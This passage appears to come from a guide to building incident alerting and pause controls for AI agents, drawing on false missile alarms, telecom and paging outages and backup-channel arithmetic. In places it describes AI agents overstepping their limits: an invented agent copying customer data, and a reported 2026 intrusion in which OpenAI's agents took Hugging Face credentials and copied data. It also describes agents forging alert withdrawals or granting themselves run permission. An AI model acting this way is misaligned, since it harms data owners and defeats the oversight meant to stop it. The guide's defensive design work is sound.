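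Reading a sample of discarded alerts is a slow way to find a filter's mistakes. The filter in the third row discards about one true alert every ten days, along with roughly 10,000 false ones. Someone who read 50 discarded alerts a day would take about 200 days on average to find a true one. Testing the filter on recordings of known dangerous behaviour is quicker. If it discards ten out of 100, the company learns of the problem the same day. But the recordings have to resemble real incidents, and a filter that recognises last year's incidents may miss a new kind.

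Each filter also takes time. In the invented Sunday incident, the responders had 15 minutes to spare, so a 10-minute second check would use up most of that time. If flags wait in a queue, a sudden burst of them can delay the check further, just when an incident is spreading.

One solution is to pause the agent at the first flag and run the second check while it waits. In the example, this would interrupt about 1,000 harmless sessions a day, or one in a thousand. If the second check takes ten minutes, each of those users loses ten minutes, but no engineer is woken for the false alerts the check removes. This works well for a coding task but would be a bad rule for an agent controlling hospital equipment, where the pause itself could hurt someone. OpenAI also layers checks that use little compute with checks that use more, but layering can only save people's attention if the company also controls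 the delay.

### Security teams and AI triage

Security analysts already work with numbers like these. They triage alerts from a company's computers, looking for the few that indicate an attack. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic interviewed analysts for *99% False Positives* (2022), whose title reflects how common some of them thought false alarms were. For many of the alerts that analysts called false, the software had correctly detected something unusual, but the activity was legitimate.

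Monitors of AI agents have the same problem. A monitor that reports hacking during a hacking test has correctly identified the activity, so making it better at recognising hacking won't remove the alert. It needs information about which targets the test allows, so that it can ignore attacks on those and page someone when the agent attacks anything else. Telling it only that "this is a hacking test" could lead it to dismiss both kinds of attack.

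AI can do some of the sorting of alerts. Melissa Turcotte, François Labrèche and Serge-Olivier Paquette (2025), who work in the security industry, trained a system on analysts' past decisions and used it in a working security centre. Over six months, it reduced the alerts shown to analysts by 61%. Its false negative rate was 1.36%, which by the usual definition means it wrongly dismissed about one in 74 alerts that deserved attention.

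Whether that is acceptable depends on what was in the missed alerts. An ordinary attack often triggers several alerts, so analysts may get another chance to catch it, but a fast AI incident may produce only one in time for them to act. The system also learned from the decisions of analysts who may have been tired. If they had wrongly dismissed a certain kind of alert, the system could learn to dismiss it too, and a test against the same decisions would count the mistake as correct.

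Ronal Singh and colleagues (2025) studied a more cautious use of AI by examining 3,090 questions that 45 security analysts asked a language model over ten months. Analysts mostly asked it to explain technical details, such as what a command does, or to improve their writing, and kept the important decisions for themselves. Using a model this way could help responders understand an urgent alert faster without letting the model discard any alerts. But the study did not measure whether the analysts caught more attacks.

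Software that keeps a true alert can still rate its severity too low, as may have happened at Hugging Face. A company that tests an AI triage system should therefore follow each planted incident all the way to a person, and record whether the software kept the alert, what severity it assigned, how long that took, and whether the responder believed it.

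## How false missile warnings were checked and withdrawn

Even a good alert system will sometimes send a false alert that people believe. Somebody then has to find the mistake and tell everyone who received the alert. American officers had to do this in November 1979 and June 1980, when their screens showed a Soviet nuclear attack that wasn't happening. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent the public a false missile alert. Its staff knew within minutes that there was no missile, but they didn't send a correction to people's phones until 38 minutes after the alert.

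### Independent sensors and rising seniority

A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine could have arrived sooner. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the false alarms for the Senate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explained that US satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, while radars on the ground tracked the missile itself. A single fault or natural event was unlikely to cause false detections in both systems.

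The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, combined the data and sent its results to three other command posts. One belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and the others were at the Pentagon and a backup site in Maryland. All three also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, so their officers could compare it with NORAD's results.

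When something looked threatening, the command posts held a telephone conference. There were three levels:

| Conference | Who joined | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers | 3,850, of which 147 concerned possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | The President and all senior leaders | 0 |

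Duty officers therefore dealt with almost everything themselves. But at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, on a threat assessment call. One of three West Coast radars had reported, with "high confidence", a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the Defense Secretary, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The first radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

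In the 1979 memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom told Brzezinski that he could have put him and the President on the line instantly, but that they would have had "only the uncertain data" to go on (Odom, 1979). This is a useful caution for anyone designing an escalation ladder, because waking a more senior person adds authority without adding evidence.

### November 1979: test data on the live system

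On the morning of 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. In *Epic Incidents of History*, a talk for software engineers, Travaglini (2023) says staff had been preparing a test. When a tape marked as test data failed to load properly, they tried an unmarked one, and its contents reached the warning computers as if they were real. This account may be right, but NORAD's commander, Hartinger, wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

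Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the President, in an account attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), that staff at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed evidence within 60 seconds that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches. Brown stressed that the satellites and radars were working normally, which meant that the lack of detections was evidence against an attack.

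The officers judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way eight minutes after the first test data. A headline on the National Security Archive's 2020 document collection gives the opposite conclusion after the same eight minutes, probably by mistake.

Ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off anyway, the latter without the President. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told President Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but his account fits Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, which mentions only a preliminary warning to missile crews.

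NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for tests but was refused the money, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a test centre away from the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Before the centre opened, test data entered the live system again on 5 and 6 March, apparently in 1980, according to a memo in the National Security Archive's collection. In one case, this happened during a test that a general was overseeing, after staff had told a station in Australia to put a switch in the wrong position.

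Software that receives an unmarked message should treat it as real, because ignoring a real attack would be worse than reacting to a test. But then one forgotten label can cause a false alarm. A company that rehearses AI incidents should therefore keep its invented data on separate computers wherever it can. When a drill has to use the live paging system, software should add "TEST" to every message and screen, so that nobody has to remember to add it.

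### June 1980: a line test that looked like an attack

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that its lines were working. Each message had the same form as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so a count of 000 could become 002 or 200.

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed many more. SAC called NORAD, which had detected nothing, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed an attack too.

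Two command posts now had missiles on their screens, but both were getting their numbers from NORAD, so the second display did not independently confirm the first. The officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the two posts' screens showed different attacks.

Ending the alert took much longer. According to NORAD's chronology, it reported all clear within about three minutes and called the data false 12 minutes later. The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that this was meant to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also set off protective measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack and stayed in the air for hours.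 The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, according to a memo released by the National Security Archive.

The officers seem to have lacked a simple procedure for announcing that a warning was false. They instead used a procedure for assessing threats, which brought more people and aircraft into an incident they were trying to end.

On 6 June, NORAD ran its live system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again. GAO lists a threat assessment conference that day, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, puts the incident below the level of such a conference.

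### How NORAD changed its heartbeat

Before June 1980, NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending to the other posts. NORAD then gave them a display of outgoing messages and added software to check that each message matched the data that went into it. It also changed the heartbeat into an ordinary communications test with no space for missile numbers. If the equipment sent a message containing missile numbers, an alarm would sound at NORAD.

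SAC also began requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. A document in the National Security Archive's collection describes "Voice Tell", a secure telephone connection that let one command post tell another immediately that a computer warning was false.

The old heartbeat had the advantage of testing the same form of message that a real warning would use, whereas a communications test can succeed even if the warning software is broken. An AI company therefore needs both a frequent heartbeat and an occasional drill that sends a responder a page labelled as a drill.

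If a company's heartbeat message read "Agents to stop: 0", one wrong digit could wake an engineer. A small error couldn't turn "Channel working, message 4,817" into an instruction, and the receiving software can use the number to detect missed messages. If no heartbeat arrives for, say, two minutes, the software should page someone and report a broken channel, without claiming that an agent has escaped.

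NORAD also added a calculated check value to its messages. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result differs. This catches errors only if the sender calculates the value before the data pass through the faulty part. In June 1980 the fault was in the equipment that assembled the messages. If that equipment had also calculated the check value after inserting the 2s, the false warning would have passed the check.

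### The call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, a former White House official, described in his memoirs how Odom rang Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. President Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Brzezinski asked Odom to call back and confirm the launch before he rang Carter. Odom's next call raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the President, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

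The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dated this episode to 9 November 1979. That date fits Gates's explanation that somebody had put exercise tapes into the computer, but it doesn't fit the hour of the episode, because Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. Officials also told reporters at the time that nobody had thought the alarm urgent enough to notify top leaders, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979).

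Kimball changed the date of the call to Brzezinski to 3 June 1980 after the National Security Archive released more documents. The hour fits, and the Archive quotes Odom on that night's conference: "I monitored the call last night – eerie." But Kimball still gives the cause as software simulating an attack, which caused the November 1979 alarm. June 1980 is the more likely date, but these accounts rely on what Brzezinski later told others about the call, and none cites a record of it made at the time. Gates may have combined two or more alarms, including Odom's documented 4 a.m. call in October.

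If the story is broadly right, Brzezinski did something sensible by asking for confirmation and setting a time at which he would stop waiting.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, published its investigation of the Hawaii alert in April 2018. The emergency agency's night supervisor had decided to hold an unannounced missile drill during the morning shift change. The day supervisor knew about the drill but thought it was for the night staff, so nobody was properly supervising the day staff who took part.

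The night supervisor called them at 8:05 a.m., pretending to be from the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", as the agency's script required, but the middle departed from the script and used the wording of a real alert, including "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert later said they heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and believed the attack was real. Colleagues listening to the same call understood that it was a drill.

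The officer chose the template for a live alert from a drop-down menu. The software asked, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and the officer clicked "yes". No second person had to approve the choice. Live and test alerts shared the same screen and the same question, so the question would have been little help even to someone who had picked the wrong template by accident. "Send a REAL missile warning to everyone in Hawaii?" would have been better. This officer might still have clicked "yes", because they believed the threat was real and meant to send a warning. Only a colleague who had heard the word "exercise" could have corrected that belief.

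| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert to phones and broadcasters |
| About 8:10 | The military confirms that there has been no launch |
| About 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction to phones and broadcasters |

Checking the facts therefore took about three minutes, and sending the correction took another 35. The cancellation stopped equipment from repeating the alert but sent nothing to people who had already read it. The agency had not planned for a false alert, so it had no prepared correction and no procedure for sending one. Its staff had to decide which type of alert to use, consult federal officials and write the text.

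Afterwards the agency required two people to approve an alert and prepared a correction that staff could send immediately.

### Recipients want a second source

While they waited, many people in Hawaii tried to find out whether the alert was true. Bhavini Murthy and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (2019) studied 14,530 Twitter posts about the alert and found that trying to authenticate it was one of the main themes before the correction. Twitter users are not typical of the population, and people who ran straight for shelter had less time to post, so the posts cannot be used to estimate what share of residents looked for confirmation first. But disaster researchers have seen people seek confirmation after many other warnings, and SAC's staff did much the same when they called NORAD.

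An engineer paged about an AI agent will probably want confirmation too, and may search dashboards for it while the agent keeps running. The colleague already on duty, Maya in the Sunday incident, can check instead.

The checker needs a source that the monitor does not use. If a monitor reads an agent's own record of its work, a second AI model reading the same record is not an independent check, just as the Pentagon's screen was not in June 1980. The receiving server's logs or the network provider's traffic records would be better evidence, if the agent cannot alter them. As in November 1979, the checker also has to know that these sources are working.

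### Setting a deadline for checking

Checking can go on indefinitely, so a company should decide beforehand when it has to end:

*time for checking = time to harm − time to act − a reserve in case the first action fails*

In the invented Sunday incident, the engineer is awake at 3:10 a.m. and the agent will finish copying data at 4:03. Allowing five minutes to pause the agent and 15 in reserve leaves 33 minutes for checking. But the agent would keep copying files during the check, so most of the data could get out even if the engineer met this deadline. A deadline for checking suits harm that comes all at once, and the default action should follow if the deadline passes without an answer. When harm builds up gradually, the engineer should still pause the agent before checking.

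### Preparing the withdrawal

Paging software can repeat Hawaii's mistake. When somebody marks an incident as resolved, the software may stop sending pages without telling the people it has already woken. The company should have a withdrawal message ready, with blanks for the details, and send it by the same channels to everyone who received the alert. For the Sunday incident it might read:

> FALSE ALARM. "HERON" DID NOT COPY CUSTOMER DATA.
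>
> This replaces the page sent at 3:03 a.m. The files were invented test data. We confirmed this from the server's own logs.
>
> Heron is still paused and can stay paused until Monday. You don't need to do anything.
>
> Maya, security desk, 3:41 a.m. Sunday

A short first notice also helps if the check will take a while. Hawaii's agency could have told the public at 8:10 that the military had detected no missile, then sent a fuller explanation later.

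A false withdrawal may do more damage than a false alert, because people who believe it will stop responding. An attacker, or an agent with access to the paging system, would have a reason to send one. The company should therefore require two people to approve each withdrawal, using credentials that no agent can access. Withdrawing an alert should not automatically restart the agent, in case the withdrawal is a mistake.

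People outside the response may also need to hear that an alert has been withdrawn. After the November 1979 false alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter, in a message forwarded by Vance (1979), that the world could reach "the brink of a precipice" without American leaders knowing. A customer or another company that has seen the effects of a false alert should get the withdrawal too.

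### Reversible and irreversible responses

Missile officers had good reason to demand strong evidence, since nobody can recall a launched missile. Pausing an AI agent is usually reversible, so a company can act on much weaker evidence. A simple calculation shows how much weaker. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is true, *C* the cost of acting on a false alert, and *L* the loss that acting on a true one would prevent. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

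*p > C ÷ (C + L)*

Suppose a pause costs $2,000 in lost work and would prevent a $1 million data leak. The engineer should pause if the chance that the alert is true is above 0.2%. Wiping the server might cost $500,000, which would raise the threshold for the same leak to 33%. For a nuclear launch, *C* is a war started by mistake, and *L* may be small because retaliation does not stop the missiles already on their way, so the threshold is close to certainty.

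The costs are invented and hard to estimate in practice, but the thresholds are so far apart that rough figures will often do.

Responding to an AI incident alert is more like starting bomber engines than launching missiles. Hart and Goldwater called starting the engines prudent, because crews would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and many more decisions were needed before a nuclear mission could begin. SAC still added a check afterwards, which was to compare two displays. This takes seconds, so even a reversible action can wait for it.

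A step that one side can reverse may still provoke the other. The National Security Archive reports that in 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, and that an official could not rule it out. Similarly, if responders pause an AI service, a customer's software might react to the outage by sending the work to another agent with weaker limits.

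Some pauses are also hard to undo. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave both copies unusable, and one managing a power supply may have to hand over control before it stops. Developers should find these cases while building the system and give each a safe stopping procedure. The page can then show the responder a button for that procedure instead of an ordinary pause button.

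## How to keep an alert channel working when networks or power fail

The fault or attack that makes an alert necessary may also disable the network that carries it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several channels that were meant to back each other up. The usual protection is an out-of-band channel, one that doesn't depend on the system in trouble. Some companies have discovered during an outage that their supposedly out-of-band channel depended on the system that had failed.

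### Outages that cut off the people repairing them

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone at Facebook ran a command to check the capacity of the network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of them, because the software meant to block such mistakes had a bug. The servers that provide the addresses of Facebook's sites to the rest of the internet were still running, but each was programmed to withdraw from the internet if it lost contact with the data centres (Facebook, 2021). That is sensible when one location has a fault and the others can take over, but this time all the servers withdrew at once.

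Plushcap dates Facebook's October 2021 outage from about 15:51 to 21:20 UTC, while ThousandEyes, a company that measures internet performance, counts more than seven hours. Facebook had a separate (out-of-band) network for emergencies, but it was down too, and the company didn't say why. Many of the tools for diagnosing faults had also stopped working. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that staff lost email and internal chat, and that their badges no longer opened the office doors. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security further delayed their access to the equipment.

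Facebook still considers the security worth the slower recovery. An AI company faces the same trade-off, because the locks that protect its servers also delay an engineer who needs to switch the servers off by hand.

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, had a similar problem on 8 July 2022. Its staff removed a filter from some routers during an upgrade, and the resulting flood of data crashed the core network that its mobile and fixed services shared. More than 12 million customers lost service. Canada's telecommunications regulator commissioned a review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which gives these times:

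| Eastern time | Since the change | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4:43 a.m. | 0 | Staff remove the filter |
| 6:00 a.m. | 1 h 17 min | Rogers' chief technology officer contacts counterparts at two rival companies |
| About 6:50 a.m. | 2 h 7 min | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 8:39 a.m. | 3 h 56 min | Rogers warns the companies that route 911 emergency calls |
| About 9:40 a.m. | Nearly 5 h | Rogers sends rivals' SIM cards to remote sites so that staff can talk |
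| 11:19 a.m. | 6 h 36 min | Rogers notifies the regulator and the operator of the public alert system |
| About 6:45 p.m. | About 14 h | Engineers identify the cause |

Rogers correctly gave the incident its highest severity rating, which called for a full emergency team. But most of the people it had to call used Rogers for both their phones and their internet. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company, and engineers working remotely couldn't reach the equipment.

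Spare SIM cards would have helped the staff to organise, but might not have ended the outage much sooner. The engineers also lacked the error logs from the failed routers, so they first suspected the wrong one of the several changes they had made that night. A responder needs one connection to receive the page and talk to colleagues, and another to control the machines. If an AI company has a backup for its paging system but not for its pause button, an engineer could receive the alert and still be unable to stop the agent.

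Rogers said it warned the 911 companies as soon as its operations centre had a connection. But its chief technology officer had reached two rivals more than two and a half hours earlier. Xona Partners points out that the warning could have come from someone outside the operations centre. A company can give that job to a named person who has a phone on another network and isn't busy with the repair.

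At about 9:40 a.m., the operator of Canada's public alert system sent an emergency alert. Rogers' alert software received it but couldn't pass it on to customers' phones. A receipt from a machine partway along the route therefore doesn't prove that the alert reached anyone.

Rogers' masts also kept transmitting after the core network failed, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers instead of switching to a rival network for 911 calls. A responder could have seen a strong signal on their phone and assumed that nobody was calling. A second SIM helps only if the paging software also tries the second number.

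Rogers later gave its incident teams backup communications from other companies and built a separate network for managing its equipment. The regulator, the CRTC, noted in a July 2024 letter (*Telecom*, 2024) that Rogers had confirmed carrying out all the recommended measures.

### The arithmetic of backup channels

Suppose a company has three ways to page an engineer, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is:

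*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%*

Now add a 5% chance of a shared fault that disables all three. In the other 95% of cases, the channels fail independently as before:

*0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1%*

The shared fault has made a complete failure about 50 times as likely. More generally, if *c* is the chance of the shared fault, *p* the chance that each channel fails by itself, and *n* the number of channels:

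*chance that all fail = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ*

| Arrangement | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three channels, 5% shared fault | 5.1% |
| Four channels, 5% shared fault | 5.0% |
| Three channels, 2.5% shared fault | 2.6% |
| Two channels, 1% shared fault | 2.0% |

Adding a fourth channel barely reduces the chance of total failure, while halving the risk of a shared fault nearly halves it. Two largely independent channels are more reliable than four that share many points of failure. For example, an app notification, a text and a call to the same phone all fail if its battery is flat.

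The failure rates in such a calculation usually come from ordinary days, which can make them too optimistic. The relevant rate is how often the channels fail during an incident, which could be far more than 5% if an agent has been interfering with the company's network.

A good record can mislead too. Rogers had rated its upgrade as high risk, but its software lowered the rating to "low" for the stage that caused the outage, because the earlier stages had gone well. Likewise, a year of successful pages mostly shows that an alert channel can handle everyday faults, and is only weak evidence that it would survive a shared fault that happens once in ten years.

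If the software tries independent channels one after another and waits five minutes after each, the third starts ten minutes after the first. For the most severe alerts, the software should use all the channels at once and stop when the responder acknowledges the alert on any of them.

### When the paging supplier fails

Many companies rely on an outside supplier to page their responders. One of the largest is PagerDuty, which takes warnings from customers' monitoring software and contacts the right person. At 03:53 UTC on 28 August 2025, a programming error in a new feature began overloading PagerDuty's internal message system. According to PagerDuty's *August 28 Kafka Outages* (2025), its systems rejected about 95% of incoming events during the 38-minute peak. Over about three and a half hours, 23% of notifications to responders were at least five minutes late.

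PagerDuty says it didn't drop any notifications completely. One of its customers, the software company Honeycomb, told its users that the outage had prevented some alerts from reaching them, according to Pingoru's *PagerDuty outage prevented Trigger and SLO notifications* (2025). Both statements can be true, because if PagerDuty rejected a warning on arrival, it never created a notification to drop.

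A customer can prepare for both failures by setting up another route, such as a second supplier or a program that phones the engineer directly. When the supplier rejects a warning, the customer's software receives an error code and can switch routes immediately. If the supplier accepts a warning but delivers it late, the only sign is a missing acknowledgement, so the software should also switch if nobody acknowledges the warning within a few minutes. In the invented Sunday incident, a 38-minute rejection would have lasted more than twice as long as the 15 minutes the responders had to spare.

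PagerDuty's public status page gave customers no updates on the problem for about two hours. The software that published updates had failed, and staff had to use a manual procedure that they had not rehearsed enough. Of the 19 high-urgency alerts that staff received, 18 concerned a less important fault and hid the main fault.

PagerDuty's engineers stabilised the system without finding the cause. The team behind the new feature didn't know it had caused the outage and extended it from 25% of traffic to 75%. The outage returned at 16:38 UTC. A customer should therefore keep its backup route active until the supplier has explained the fault, even if pages are arriving normally again.

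A second paging supplier may rely on the same infrastructure as the first without its customers realising. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, spread from one database service in northern Virginia to many websites and apps, including Signal, a messaging app that a security team might well choose as its backup. Before paying for a second paging service, a company should ask both suppliers which cloud provider and region they use, and which companies carry their texts and calls.

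### Ten hours without mains power

The electricity grid collapsed across Spain and Portugal at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on 28 April 2025, and in some places the power stayed off for about ten hours. Luke Kehoe of Ookla, a company that measures network performance, used signal data from phones to track what happened to the mobile networks.

*How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* (Kehoe, 2025) found that small sites with little or no backup power failed within half an hour. After two hours, about 12% of users on the worst-affected Spanish network had no service. Losses then slowed, probably because larger masts had batteries that lasted four to six hours. They rose sharply again as those batteries ran out. Between 9 and 10 p.m., more than half of mobile users in many regions had no service. In parts of Andalusia, more than half still had none at 6 a.m.

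The choice of network made a large difference in Portugal. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, reports that at each network's worst point, just over 16% of MEO's users had no service, compared with nearly 30% for NOS, almost 70% for Vodafone and more than 90% for DIGI. MEO had higher-capacity batteries at more of its sites. DIGI was still building its network, and its users were without service for more than a day.

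Someone with SIM cards from both MEO and NOS probably had more than a 5% chance of losing service on both. Multiplying MEO's 16% by NOS's 30% gives about 5%, but that assumes the networks fail independently, and masts in the same town lose mains power at the same moment. NOS and Vodafone also share equipment at rural sites, so an engineer in the countryside with a SIM from each might depend on the same mast for both.

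*The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, reports that some people couldn't make calls or send texts even though their phones showed a connection. Home internet had failed, so people turned to the mobile networks just as operators were reducing capacity to save their batteries.

Landlines did badly too. Old copper lines often carried enough electricity to run a simple telephone, but fibre needs a powered box in the home. Lusa (2025) reported that Portugal's communications regulator found that access to the emergency number, 112, was severely restricted on fixed lines but worked wherever at least one mobile network was still running.

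FM radio had no apparent failures, since its few main transmitters have generators and a small receiver can run for up to 50 hours on two batteries. Satellite links worked normally for anyone who could power the equipment, according to the Catalan news site Ebre Digital. Portugal's radio network for police and firefighters had more difficulty because it has 550 base stations and about two dozen mobile generators, too few to reach every station before its batteries died.

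Most of the internet's central equipment stayed on during the blackout. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that traffic at four large exchange points, where networks pass data to each other, fell by 33% to 70% within minutes. It never stopped, because routers and data centres had batteries and generators. One large data centre lost part of its power hours later, when its generators began to fail.

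An AI company's agents in a data centre with generators could have kept working through the blackout while the engineers responsible for them had no phone signal. A colleague abroad is useful, since a power cut in California won't affect a phone in London. But distance isn't always enough. Morocco kept its electricity that day, yet some of its internet traffic slowed because it normally passed through Spain.

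Spain is preparing a decree that would require large mobile companies to keep service running for at least four hours without mains power, according to Engadget's *Spain will require carriers to keep mobile networks live during power outages*. The requirement would cover half the population within the first year. Four hours is enough for most power cuts, but the worst losses of service in April 2025 came eight to ten hours after the grid failed. Responders should use the first hours of a power cut to contact colleagues and agree on a plan, including whether to pause any agents that nobody will be able to supervise once service fails.

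### Choosing between channels

The running times below for phones, masts, radios and landlines follow INESC TEC. The other entries describe typical equipment, and individual models differ.

| Channel | Depends on | Without mains power | Wakes people? | Confirms receipt? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App notification | Paging supplier, internet, phone | Phone about 20 hours; masts 2 to 8 hours | Yes, if it overrides silent mode | Yes, when the responder taps it | One changed setting can silence it |
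| Text | Mobile network, phone | As above | Poorly, with one short tone | Only if the responder replies | Can arrive late without warning |
| Voice call | Phone network, phone | As above | Yes, with repeated ringing | Yes, if the responder presses a key | Voicemail may answer |
| Pager | Paging company's transmitters | Pager for weeks; transmitters vary | Yes | Most models can't | Few areas still have good coverage |
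| Landline | Phone company, copper or fibre line | Copper often works; fibre needs a battery at home | Yes | Yes, if someone answers | Reaches only one place |
| Satellite messenger | Satellites, a clear view of the sky | Usually days | Unreliable indoors | Yes, on two-way models | A roof can block the signal |
| Two-way radio | Handset, usually a base station | Handset more than 12 hours; base station until its batteries run out | Only if left on and loud | Yes, by voice | Limited range |
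| Broadcast radio | Transmitter with a generator | Receiver up to 50 hours | Only if left on | No | Can't page one person |
| Siren | Wiring and a battery | As long as its battery lasts | Yes, everyone nearby | No | Gives no details |
| Person at the door | Somebody awake who has the address | No limit | Yes | Yes | Slow |

No single channel works in every situation. For everyday use, an app notification and a voice call to a second number work well together, provided the call doesn't go through the app's supplier. A siren suits a staffed data centre, where people can go to a screen and find out what is wrong. Satellite messengers are better for reaching colleagues once a responder is awake than for waking the responder, because a device in a bedroom may have no view of the sky.

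The company can also send someone to the responder's door, which relies on almost none of the infrastructure the other channels use. A security guard or a neighbour with a key could go. If the journey takes 25 minutes, the company has to send someone soon after the first page fails, and an incident as fast as the Sunday one might still be over before they arrive.

Some countries give approved users' calls priority when the phone network is busy. The United States does this through the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service for landlines and the Wireless Priority Service for mobile phones. Britain has a similar scheme for mobile phones. Spain's draft rules include procedures for giving some traffic priority in a crisis, according to CNMC (2026), the country's competition regulator.

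These schemes help when a network is overloaded, as in the first hours of the Iberian blackout, but not when a mast's battery has run out. An AI company would have to apply and might not qualify. The American services also require the caller to dial a special number or code, so an automatic page wouldn't get priority unless the supplier had arranged it. This makes them more useful for calls between responders than for waking them.

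### A channel that works but isn't safe

During the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agents had obtained every type of credential that Hugging Face's internal messaging platform used by 16:28 UTC on 12 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. More than eight hours later, they were still copying data from Hugging Face's systems.

An intruder with that sort of access may be able to read the responders' plans and see which credentials they intend to replace next. With some credentials, an intruder can also post as a colleague, with a message such as "False alarm, I've restarted it, go back to bed." Messages could still have arrived on time, and heartbeat checks would have passed. Responders who discover such a theft have to assume that spying and impersonation are possible, whether or not the agents did either.

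If an intruder has access to the alert channel, responders need to move to one that the intruder can't enter. The new channel should have its own accounts and passwords, because an intruder who controls the company's single sign-on system (one login for many services) may be able to open every app connected to it. Personal phones that have never held company credentials are safer than work laptops. The company should set this up beforehand, since people under pressure tend to create a new group in the app they already use.

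If someone posts the link to the new channel in the old chat, the intruder can follow it. The incident leader should instead phone each responder, using numbers from a printed list, and check that everyone in the new group is on the list. Software can now imitate a familiar voice, so a responder who receives an unexpected call should hang up and call back on the listed number.

This takes perhaps ten minutes for a team of six. Responders shouldn't wait for it before pausing an agent, which they can do over any available channel. But a message telling them to stand down, restart an agent or restore its access needs confirmation on the safe channel.

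### Heartbeats and expiring permissions

A heartbeat tests only the part of the route it travels. If it goes from the monitor to the paging supplier, it won't detect a fault between the supplier and the engineer's phone. The heartbeat should go silently all the way to the phone, and the phone should reply.

The company also needs a program that detects when the heartbeat stops. If that program runs on the company's own network, the same fault may stop both, as happened with Facebook's diagnostic tools in its 2021 outage. To avoid this, the company can run the program on a different cloud provider and send its alarms through a different paging supplier.

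If the phone has received no heartbeat for, say, ten minutes, its app can sound an alarm without any network. An engineer in Madrid would have learned that evening that pages could no longer get through, and could have driven somewhere with a signal or handed over to a colleague. But phones often lose their connection briefly, and an alarm for every gap would soon cause the alert fatigue that is well known in hospitals. Waiting longer before sounding the alarm reduces needless alarms but leaves the engineer unreachable for longer.

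A company could make its riskiest agents' permission to run expire every ten minutes. A server would renew it only while at least one responder's phone was answering heartbeats. If the alert channel broke, the agents would pause within ten minutes, so no one would have to send a stop command over a network that may not work.

With this method, a failure at a phone company could also halt expensive research. Staff who lose a day's work to a false stop will want to extend the ten-minute limit to ten hours, which would defeat the purpose. The permission server also becomes a target, since an agent that could issue its own permissions would never stop. The method suits a few dangerous experiments that can pause safely, rather than every agent in the company.

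### Drills, paper lists and a place to meet

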